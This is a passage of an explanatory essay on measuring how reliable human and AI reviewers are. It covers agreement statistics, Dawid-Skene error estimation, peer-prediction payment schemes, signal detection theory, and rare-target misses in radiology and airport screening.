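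We can't tell from either statistic whether the annotators judged policy compliance better the second time, because the meeting changed the question they were answering as well as their answers. High agreement with the final labels would also have been easy to reach. After weighting the sample to represent all 2,160 conversations in the study, Im found that a rule of always answering "compliant" would match the labels 68.8% of the time, and that none of the four automated evaluators matched them more often.

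The same conflict appears in a larger study of expert judgement, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms from human and AI peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist assessed the same criticisms, which produced 908 criticisms with two assessments each. The scientists rated a criticism's significance only if they thought it correct, and its evidence only if they also thought it at least marginally significant, so these two ratings cover fewer criticisms.

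| Question | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence for it? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

For the same answers about correctness, kappa is 0.28 and AC1 is 0.82, which are "fair" and "almost perfect" on a scale researchers often use. Kim and colleagues treat AC1 as the main measure because the answers are so lopsided.

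The counts are more informative than either label. Both scientists accepted 743 of the 908 criticisms, so they must have both rejected about 36 and split on about 129. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. The results also differ between human and AI criticisms. The scientists both rejected about 11 of the criticisms from human reviewers and split on 87. They both rejected about 25 of those from AI systems and split on 42. Kappa reflects this difference (0.12 against 0.47), but AC1 barely does (0.81 against 0.84).

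These data are good enough to estimate the average share of criticisms that scientists accept, but they are weak grounds for marking a particular criticism wrong on one scientist's word. Some of the disagreements may come from the instructions, which told scientists to answer "not correct" if they had even slight doubt, and nobody trained the scientists or compared their standards beforehand. An employer in this position would do well to publish the full table of counts, or at least how often a second reviewer confirms a flag.

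### Estimating each reviewer's errors without known answers

With three or more reviewers, the pattern of agreement can show who is more reliable. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method does this by alternating between guessing the right answers and estimating how often each reviewer errs. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true answers from the various answers on record.

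Suppose moderators X, Y and Z all judge the same 240 posts. The first step is to guess the correct answers by majority vote, which labels 72 posts harmful and 168 fine.

The second step is to draw up an error table for each moderator, treating those guesses as correct. X flagged 61 of the 72 "harmful" posts (84.7%) and 27 of the 168 "fine" ones (16.1%). Y and Z each flagged 51 of the "harmful" posts (70.8%) and 29 of the "fine" ones (17.3%).

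The third step is to use the error tables to work out how likely each post is to be harmful. Majority voting put 30% of posts in the harmful group. For a post that only X flagged, the two possibilities have these weights:

- harmful: 0.30 × 0.847 × 0.292 × 0.292 ≈ 0.022
- fine: 0.70 × 0.161 × 0.827 × 0.827 ≈ 0.077

Y and Z each have a 0.292 chance of missing a harmful post and a 0.827 chance of passing a fine one. The probability that the post is harmful is therefore 0.022 ÷ (0.022 + 0.077), or about 22%, whereas majority voting had treated it as certainly fine.

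The method then returns to the second step and recalculates the error tables, counting this post as 0.22 of a harmful post and 0.78 of a fine one. It repeats the cycle until the figures stop changing.

| Who flagged the post | Posts | Majority vote | Probability harmful after one cycle | Final probability harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 19 | harmful | 97% | 95% |
| X and one other | 42 | harmful | 77% | 86% |
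| Y and Z but not X | 11 | harmful | 57% | 18% |
| X alone | 27 | fine | 22% | 67% |
| Y alone or Z alone | 58 | fine | 10% | 7% |
| Nobody | 83 | fine | 1% | 2% |

In the final error tables, X catches 90% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 10% of fine ones, while Y and Z catch 50% and wrongly flag 25%. The method's final label matches X's on every post. If the final tables are right, the method labels 90% of posts correctly, compared with 83% for majority voting.

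The method identified X as the best moderator from agreement rates, without prior information about who was best. X agrees with each colleague on 63% of posts, while Y and Z agree with each other on only 58%. If moderators' mistakes are unrelated, they agree mainly because they both tend to be right, so the moderator who is right most often will agree most with the others.

*TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) suggests using the error tables to target training and revise guidelines, since they show which categories a reviewer mixes up. But with ten categories, each table contains 90 separate error rates, and a reviewer who has judged only a few hundred items can't provide good estimates of them all. The paper proposes variants of the model to reduce this overfitting. The method also needs a suitable starting guess, because a solution in which every "harmful" really means "fine", and every reviewer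 is usually wrong, fits the data just as well as the intended one. Starting from the majority vote avoids this solution.

### When the dissenter is right

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the Dawid-Skene model assumes reviewers behave consistently and make errors independently of one another, given an item's true answer. Reviewers who have had the same training or read the same ambiguous policy easily break the second assumption.

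Suppose X, an expert, judges all 100 posts in a batch correctly. Y and Z had the same trainer, who misread one clause, so they make the same mistake on 20 posts and judge the other 80 correctly. Because Y and Z never differ, the model's best-fitting solution treats both as perfect and X as wrong on 20% of posts. More posts of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in this solution, and a manager who trusted its error tables would send the expert for retraining. Majority voting would also get those 20 posts wrong, but it doesn't estimate each reviewer's error rate.

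Difficult items cause trouble too, since people tend to make their errors on the same ones. GLAD, an extension that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, adds a value for each item. The probability that a reviewer is right is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−αβ)),

where α is her ability and β is how easy the item is. A reviewer with an ability of 2 gets an item with β = 1 right 88% of the time, and a hard item with β = 0.1 right 55% of the time. Someone twice as able would get the hard item right only 60% of the time. GLAD therefore treats a very hard item as close to a coin toss for everybody, which suits a blurry photograph. It doesn't suit a policy question that one specialist finds easy and everyone else gets wrong.

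Known answers can help correct these errors. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene method to labels from two AI models and took the starting error tables from 400 human-labelled items. With two labellers and no other information, many different pairs of error tables fit the data equally well, so the results depended heavily on the human labels. But later cycles can drift away from the starting tables. Holding known answers fixed throughout would be safer, particularly if they include the cases on which one good reviewer keeps disagreeing with the rest.

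### Paying for honest answers when nobody knows the right one

Paying reviewers whenever they match a colleague, which a company might consider if it has no reference answers, can discourage honesty. Suppose harmful posts are uncommon and hard to spot, so that a colleague will call a post harmful only 40% of the time when a reviewer judges it harmful, and 10% of the time when she judges it fine. If she is paid for matching, she will earn more on average by always saying "fine", even about posts she believes are harmful.

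Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, removes this incentive. The reviewer still gives only her answer, but the company turns it into a forecast of what a randomly chosen colleague will say. The forecast chance that the colleague will say "harmful" is 40% if she says "harmful" and 10% if she says "fine". The company then pays her according to how accurate the forecast was, for example £1 minus the square of the error.

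| She reports | Pay if colleague says harmful | Pay if colleague says fine | Average pay if she judged it harmful | Average pay if she judged it fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 64p | 84p | **76p** | 82p |
| Fine | 19p | 99p | 67p | **91p** |

Honesty pays best in both cases, as long as the colleague is honest too. Everyone being honest is therefore an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by being the only one to depart from it. But the company has to know the 40% and 10% figures in advance, and it would struggle to get them for a new kind of content.

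Prelec's "truth serum" doesn't require the company to know such figures. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposes asking each person two things: her own answer, and what share of people she thinks will give each possible answer. The score for an answer is

log(share who gave it ÷ geometric mean of the shares people predicted).

The Bayesian truth serum rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and a separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of reviewers find a joke offensive and expect 40% of reviewers to agree, while the other 70% expect only 15% to find it offensive. The geometric mean of the predictions for "offensive" is about 20%, so that answer scores log(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about +0.40. "Not offensive" scores about −0.09, because 70% of reviewers chose it and the mean prediction was roughly 77%. The minority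 answer scores higher here, so reviewers have no general reason to side with the majority.

The argument for honesty depends on how people estimate what others think. Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004) relates the explanation that people who truly hold an opinion tend to give higher estimates of how many others share it. A reviewer who finds the joke offensive will therefore expect the group to underestimate how many people feel as she does, so her real opinion seems to her the answer most likely to turn out more common than predicted. The proof assumes a large group of people who start with the same background beliefs, revise them rationally and expect one another to be honest.

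Asking people to predict how others will answer can also help identify the correct answer when most people are wrong. A 2017 paper by Prelec, Seung and McCoy develops this idea into a method that picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, many people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and those who know that it is Harrisburg often also know that others get it wrong. Suppose 35% of people answer that Philadelphia isn't the capital, but the average prediction for that answer was 25%. The method would pick that answer even though most people rejected it. This works because better-informed people can foresee the majority's error. The Dawid-Skene method doesn't collect these predictions.

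The main objection to both payment schemes is that honesty is only one of several equilibria. If everyone under the peer-prediction scheme says "fine" without reading, each earns 99p per post, compared with an average of about 89p when everyone is honest. A reviewer who started reading and flagged a harmful post would get only 84p for it. The truth serum has a similar weakness, since people who all swapped the meanings of "harmful" and "fine" would get the same scores. More realistically, reviewers could all look for swear words instead of judging harm. Their answers would agree closely, and neither scheme would detect that they were answering an easier question.

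These methods can at best get people to say what they think, so they don't remove a bias that the whole team shares. If every member mistakes satire for hate speech, they will all sincerely report that view and sincerely predict that their colleagues will agree. A modest number of gold items would probably do more than these methods to stop a team from settling on "fine". The truth serum's second question seems better suited to a survey about a few dozen disputed policy questions than to a queue of thousands of posts.

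### When disagreement is information

Disagreement between reviewers can reveal a gap in their guidelines. Im's annotators agreed poorly on policy compliance, partly because their guidelines left unclear whether a misstep still counted as a violation if the agent corrected it. A later meeting exposed a second gap, which concerned customers who confirm a request but leave before the agent carries it out. The new rule for these cases affected 7 of the 120 conversations. People who score red-team attacks can also disagree because their guidelines leave unclear what counts as success.

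Disagreement can also mean that reviewers understand the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. Annotators with the same values may therefore choose different answers. The remedy is to rewrite the question, but people whose values differ would disagree even if the question were clear. Comparing how different groups answer particular items, or interviewing annotators about what they thought the words meant, can help distinguish these cases.

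In some work, a manager should want people to differ. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper, using an AI model that they had checked against human labels. Two human reviewers made essentially the same criticism in about 3% of pairs, and two AI reviewers did so in about 21%. Despite agreeing more often, the AI reviewers were not more accurate. On average, 82–86% of their criticisms of a paper were correct, compared with 92% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best. An editor who replaced three people with three AI systems would get less varied criticism. Part of the gap in agreement may come from the instructions, which limited the AI reviewers to five major criticisms and so pushed them towards the same obvious problems.

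Removing items on which reviewers disagree raises agreement by construction, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the remaining data are better. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged AI answers to 720 prompts, with two students on each prompt. When the researchers removed the items with the largest disagreements, weighted kappa for the ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.70. They took this as a sign that the remaining data were of high quality, but agreement would have risen even if the students had been careless.

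The same students rated each answer separately on a five-point scale and, at another time, chose between the two answers to each prompt. Only about a quarter of the items that caused large disagreements in one format did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on how researchers ask than on the items themselves. That is probably partly true, but two people's answers are a very noisy measure of how contentious an item is, so the overlap would have been low in any case. Ten people per item would show much more clearly whether the same items caused disagreement in both formats.

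### Asking the same person twice

Repeat questions help to separate a difference of opinion from carelessness or indecision. Suppose each reviewer has a settled view on every yes-or-no item but accidentally gives the opposite answer 10% of the time. She will match her own earlier answer on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. Two reviewers who held identical views would also agree on 82%. If they in fact agree on 70%, then the share of items on which their views differ, s, satisfies

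0.82(1 − s) + 0.18s = 0.70,

which gives about 19%. Without the repeats, a manager couldn't tell how much of the 30% disagreement was accidental. The calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answers, so the repeats should come some time later, but not so late that the policy or the person's views have changed.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's study shows that apparent disagreement between reviewers can come largely from individual reviewers being inconsistent. When students judged which of two answers was better, agreement between different students had a weighted kappa of 0.38 or 0.40, depending on the format. Agreement between a student's choices in one format and the same student's ratings in the other was only 0.50. The change of format makes this a harder test than a simple repeat, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

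Ghafouri and colleagues use repeats to test whether an annotator had a preference at all. They borrow from research on opinion surveys, where people often answer questions they have never thought about. In their scheme, an answer that changes at random is a "non-attitude", which a company should exclude or give less weight. An answer that changes with the wording is a preference constructed on the spot, and better questions may help. An illogical answer to a clear item suggests a fault in the task or a lack of attention. Only answers that stay stable over time and across wordings should be treated as real preferences.

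Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. In 44 cases, the same person had scored an identical prompt and answer at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These proportions apply only to cases that were already inconsistent, not to preference data as a whole. The researchers also assigned the categories themselves, and a score may have depended on what else the person saw that day.

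Wording noticeably affected ratings in PluriHarms, another dataset, where people rated how harmful a request was from 0 to 100. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the comparisons differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another. The dataset excluded people who failed attention checks, so carelessness is a less likely explanation. However, three pairs is a small sample, and an annotator might see a difference in harm between requests that a researcher considers equivalent.

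Dropping inconsistent reviewers may change the results as well as reduce noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Consistency may also be easier for people who rate almost everything as extremely harmful, since their scores have little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering would produce better reward models. They suggest repeating about 5% of items as an affordable check of consistency. An employer would be sensible to look at who fails it, and on what kind of item, before removing anyone.

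A judge can be almost perfectly consistent and still make serious errors. Im had an AI model judge each of the 2,160 customer-service conversations twice, and it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Its verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. The model also passed all 11 of the human-labelled conversations in which the agent had made a change to a customer's records that it should not have.

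## Telling skill from strictness when serious cases are rare

One moderator may remove twice as many posts as a colleague because she is worse at recognising harmless ones, or because she removes borderline posts that he leaves up. Kappa could be equally low in both cases. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar research in the 1950s, measures skill and strictness separately.

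### Two numbers for each reviewer

The theory assumes that each item leaves the reviewer with an impression of how harmful it is. Harmful items leave stronger impressions on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so an aggressive joke may look worse than a veiled threat. The reviewer flags every item whose impression exceeds her threshold. Her skill is the distance between the two groups' average impressions, in standard deviations, and her strictness depends on where she sets the threshold.

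If the impressions in both groups form bell curves of equal width, we can calculate both quantities from her hit rate and false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) ÷ 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(10%) is −1.28, z(20%) is −0.84, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(90%) is 1.28. Someone who guesses has a d′ (pronounced "d-prime") of 0. The threshold c is 0 when it lies midway between the two averages, positive for a reviewer reluctant to flag, and negative for a strict one.

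| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Ben | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Clara | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

Anna and Ben are equally skilled, and either could get the other's results by moving their threshold. Clara misses as many harmful items as Anna and raises as many false alarms as Ben, so both are better reviewers than she is, however the employer weighs the two kinds of error.

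If 100 of 1,000 items are harmful, Ben catches 10 more of them than Anna and wrongly flags 90 more acceptable ones. The employer should decide as a matter of policy whether that is worthwhile, then use borderline examples to show both reviewers where the line falls. Clara needs training, more time or better tools. Telling her to flag fewer items wouldn't be enough, because lowering her false-alarm rate to Anna's 10% would also lower her hit rate to about 66%.

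Detecting these differences takes many gold items. If Anna and Clara each judged 25 harmful and 25 acceptable items, the standard error of the difference between their d′ values would be 0.60, larger than the difference itself (0.44). They would need nearly 190 items of each kind for the difference to reach two standard errors. A perfect hit rate makes d′ infinite, so analysts usually add half an item to each count before calculating it.

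The formulas can mislead if harmful items vary more than acceptable ones, which seems likely when "harmful" covers both open threats and coded ones. Suppose reviewers' impressions of harmful items average 2.5 standard deviations above their impressions of acceptable ones, but are spread one and a half times as widely. Of two equally perceptive reviewers, one with a false-alarm rate of 10% would have a d′ of 2.1, and one with a rate of 1% would have a d′ of 2.4. A small difference in d′ is therefore weak evidence about skill when two reviewers have very different thresholds.

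### How costs and rarity set the right threshold

The best threshold depends on the share of harmful items, p, and on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A reviewer should flag an item if her impression of it is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful item as from an acceptable one, where

β = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

If the bell curves have equal spread, this puts the threshold at c = ln(β) ÷ d′. The table gives the results for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12.

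| Harmful items | A miss is as bad as | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 false alarms | −1.08 | 98% | 51% |
| 10% | 10 false alarms | −0.05 | 87% | 16% |
| 1% | 10 false alarms | 1.08 | 49% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 false alarms | 0 | 86% | 14% |

In a queue where 1% of items are harmful, a reviewer with Anna's skill should miss half of the harmful items if a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, she should catch 86% of them and accept wrongly flagging one acceptable item in seven. A low hit rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. An employer that tells reviewers to miss nothing but also complains about false alarms leaves each reviewer to guess how much worse a miss is.

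### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Employers rarely know reviewers' hit rates in ordinary work. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) presents a way to compare skill without them, using 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration.

These departments typically gave each X-ray to whichever radiologist was on call. Among patients who came to the same place at similar times, the choice of radiologist was therefore close to random, so each radiologist should have had about the same share of patients with pneumonia. The researchers calculated each radiologist's diagnosis rate and miss rate. The miss rate is the share of all the radiologist's patients who went home undiagnosed but were diagnosed with pneumonia within ten days. The researchers couldn't count false alarms, because once a patient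 has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether he had pneumonia.

Random assignment largely makes up for this gap. Suppose one radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in 9% of her patients and misses it in another 0.5%, while a second diagnoses it in 12% and misses it in another 1.5%. Random assignment gives both the same share of ill patients, so the second must have correctly diagnosed pneumonia in one percentage point fewer of her patients. Since she made three points more diagnoses, she must have made four points more wrong ones. A stricter radiologist of equal skill would have missed fewer cases, so she must be less skilled than the first.

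In the actual data, radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases on average. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, miss rates differed by 0.7 percentage points between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

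Chan and colleagues then fitted a model that measures skill as the correlation between a radiologist's impression and the patient's condition. This correlation averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. Radiologists behaved as though a missed case was on average 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of the variation in miss rates. According to the researchers' own summary, *The role of diagnostic skill* (Microeconomic Insights), removing differences in how radiologists weighed the two errors would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on miss rates.

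Less skilled radiologists have a good reason to diagnose more patients. If a miss is 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, a radiologist should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds about 13% (1 ÷ 7.7). A less skilled radiologist can confidently rule out pneumonia in fewer healthy patients, so more of them stay above that threshold. If 5.1% of patients are ill, as the researchers estimate, the model implies that a radiologist with a correlation of 0.93 should diagnose about 9.5% of patients and one with a correlation of 0.76 about 12%.

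Making everyone use the same threshold can therefore do harm. When the researchers simulated this, unnecessary diagnoses fell but missed cases rose, and the overall result worsened. In the simulations, raising the least skilled quarter of radiologists to the 25th percentile of skill reduced both kinds of error and helped more than any rule about thresholds. A manager who notices that one moderator removes more posts than her colleagues should check what harmful posts she misses before telling her to remove fewer. A platform could copy the radiologist study if it assigned posts to moderators at random and later learned, perhaps from users' reports, which of the posts left up were harmful.

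The main threat to the study is that some radiologists may have had sicker patients, which would raise both their diagnosis rate and their miss rate. Chan and colleagues checked 77 characteristics of patients and their X-ray orders, and found small imbalances across all 104 local units. In the 44 units where patients' ages were balanced, the other characteristics were nearly balanced too, and the link between diagnosing more and missing more was even stronger. The exact split between skill and preferences is less certain because it depends on the model's assumptions. "Skill" here may also include effort, since the more skilled radiologists wrote shorter reports but spent longer on them.

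### Why people miss rare targets

Pneumonia is common compared with many things reviewers look for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In their simulated baggage-screening experiment, the miss rate rose from 7% when half the images contained a target to 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

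Many later experiments have found it too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most a tenth of images contain one. The effect also applies to particular kinds of target when those kinds are rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players missed only 8% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 73% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A moderator who often sees harassment might therefore still miss a rare kind of threat, although some of the game's rare items may have been harder to see.

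Experts also miss more cases when those cases are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans as a single set, so half the scans they saw contained cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work. In a Scientific American article, *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers suggests that about half of the cancers missed in screening may be missed because cancer is rare. That is a rough guess from a small study, and the radiologists may also have read more carefully in a special session than in a busy clinic.

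One of several explanations for the effect is that people change their threshold, which would make sense because the best threshold depends on how rare targets are. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that people searching for rare targets typically make fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits. They also give up sooner on images without a target. If they stop too early, they may never look at the target they miss, and lowering their threshold for flagging what they do see wouldn't help.

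Some misses may be slips in responding. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people who had become used to answering "no" quickly could catch many of their misses when they had a chance to correct their last answer. An undo button would be an easy remedy for such slips. But in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues attribute most misses to wandering attention. In their experiment, 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of images. Breaks or more varied work might prevent attention lapses better than an undo button would.

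Making people slow down has not solved the problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list failed remedies that include a delay before people can answer and an eye tracker that shows them which areas they haven't checked. Asking people to pick the item that most resembles a target eliminated the effect, but it produces something like a false alarm on every image without a target. When researchers then asked whether the chosen item was a target, the effect returned.

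### Planting threats in airport scans

Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the system immediately displays a message that the threat was not real. The airport records the share of projected threats she detects. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener whose detection rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before she can resume screening.

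Threat image projection gives airports regular data on an event that otherwise almost never happens. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport, in line with the 80–90% in earlier studies. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap doesn't show how far projection overstates real detection, but it is a reason not to assume that screeners catch real threats as often as projected ones.

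Screeners may detect some projected threats because they look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images, with at least 12 people judging each one. After correcting for deliberate oversampling of missed threats, they found that 24% of images had visible faults, such as a weapon that appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed a threat where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% of images had at least one of these problems. The rate was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into a bag or suitcase, so airports could reduce the problem by projecting more threats into bags. The study didn't test whether using the system improves the detection of real threats.

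A hit rate also can't distinguish a skilled screener from one who flags everything. Airports already have most of the data they need to correct this, because almost every ordinary bag is harmless, so the share of ordinary bags that a screener flags is close to her false-alarm rate. A screener who detects 88% of projected threats has a d′ of 2.8 if she flags 5% of ordinary bags, but 2.0 if she flags 20%. A platform could do the same for moderators by measuring hit rates on harmful gold items and estimating false-alarm rates from flags on ordinary items, after subtracting an estimate of the correct flags.

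Planted items may improve detection as well as measure it. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. The researchers sometimes added 50 images with feedback, either as a block in the middle or scattered throughout. Both arrangements made the students better at finding the other Ts, for which they got no feedback. When the added images were scattered, all 50 contained a T, which raised the share of images with a T to 25%.

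In a second experiment, 160 people searched for both Ts and Os. The more often a letter appeared in the planted images, the more people improved at detecting it, and they did not improve at detecting a letter that never appeared there. If the same is true of moderation, planting spam would not help reviewers notice rare threats of violence, so an employer should plant every kind of item that reviewers must not miss.

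The third experiment, which tracked the eyes of 32 people, suggests why the benefit was so narrow. Their average hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6% with planted images. They looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in those images, but they didn't inspect more items before answering that there was no target. A fourth experiment suggested that planted images help by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone.

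Becker and colleagues argue that planted images improve people's ability to find targets, because hits rose without a significant increase in false alarms. Their eye-tracking data support this, but the false-alarm rates are weak evidence. If false alarms started at 1%, lowering the threshold for reporting a target enough to raise hits from 68.0% to 75.6% would raise false alarms only to about 1.8%, an increase that a small experiment could easily miss. An earlier experiment with bursts of frequent targets and feedback also found more hits, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that false alarms increased too. Planting also takes reviewers' time that could be used in other ways, such as having two people screen each case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over this double screening.

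Planted items are therefore likely to change the behaviour an employer wants to measure. Suppose a moderator has Anna's skill, 1% of her ordinary queue is harmful, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Her best threshold gives a hit rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. Her employer now makes 50 of her 1,000 weekly items gold, half of them harmful, so about 3.5% of what she sees is harmful. If she adjusts her threshold to that figure, her hit rate will rise to 72% and her false-alarm rate to 6.1%. Each week she will catch about two more harmful items among her 950 ordinary ones and wrongly flag about 42 more acceptable ones. That is a bad exchange if her old threshold was right, but a good one if she had been far too reluctant to flag. If the employer stops planting items, her hit rate may fall again, and her gold score would then no longer describe her work.

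### Test sets for breast-screening readers

Another option is to test people away from their ordinary work. Breast screening relies on this because real results accumulate slowly. In North America, screening finds only about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, and a missed cancer may not be found until the next screening, one to three years later. *Look how far we have come*, which describes an international training scheme for readers of breast scans, says an audit can take several years to collect enough data to classify one reader.

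All readers in the British screening programme take PERFORMS, a test of 60 cases with an unusually large share of difficult cancers. One measure of their performance is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen cancer more suspicious than a randomly chosen scan without cancer. AUC therefore measures skill without depending on a threshold. Under the equal bell-curve model, Anna and Ben would both have an AUC of 93% and Clara would have 88%.

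Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, compared the PERFORMS scores of 447 readers with three years of their real work. They divided the readers into four groups by how many cancers they detected and how many women they recalled for further tests. Both high-detection groups, the one with many recalls and the one with few, had higher AUCs than the group with low detection and many recalls.

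The relationship was statistically significant but weak. The reported test statistic implies that the four groups account for only about 4% of the variation in AUC. The true relationship is probably stronger, because grouping readers discards information and real detection rates depend a lot on luck. Even so, these results don't justify dismissing a reader over one poor test. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) say in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?* that PERFORMS "accurately reflects" real reading, which seems too strong a claim on this evidence.

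*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* found closer relationships in a study of 41 readers. It compared their test results with the change in their real detection rates between two periods around the year they first took a test set. The change correlated at 0.69 with sensitivity (the share of cancers they flagged on the test) and at −0.53 with specificity (the share of cancer-free cases they passed). Readers whose detection improved most therefore tended to flag more test cases, both with and without cancer, as we would expect if they were stricter. Some may have become more skilled too, but we can't tell from a higher detection rate unless we also know how many healthy women they recalled.

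Test sets can also be designed to reduce false alarms. In 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set that focused on features that don't require a recall. Chen and colleagues compared 317 readers' results on ordinary sets taken before and after it, and report a significantly lower recall rate afterwards. The readers could have learned to recognise harmless features, or only become more reluctant to recall anyone. Telling which requires knowing their hit rate.

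A test set is probably better for comparing skill than for predicting how many serious items people will miss at work, where such items are rare. In the hospital experiment by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed many more of the same cancers when cancer was rare. An employer could use a test set to decide who needs training, and plant a few items in the real queue to check how people set their thresholds there.

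### Scoring confidence

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure the reviewer was. A reviewer is well calibrated if she is right about 70% of the time when she says she is 70% sure, about 90% of the time when she says 90%, and so on. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. It is the average, over all her answers, of the squared difference between her stated confidence and the result, which is 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. A lower score is better.

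Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time. If she always claims to be 90% sure, her score is

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25.

If she claims 70%, it is

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21.

Someone who is right with probability p and claims confidence q can expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Her claim affects only the first term, so she does best by setting q equal to p. A scoring rule that rewards honesty in this way is called proper. Some plausible rules are not proper. For example, if an employer paid her in proportion to the confidence she placed on the correct answer, she would earn most by claiming 100% whenever she was more than 50% sure.

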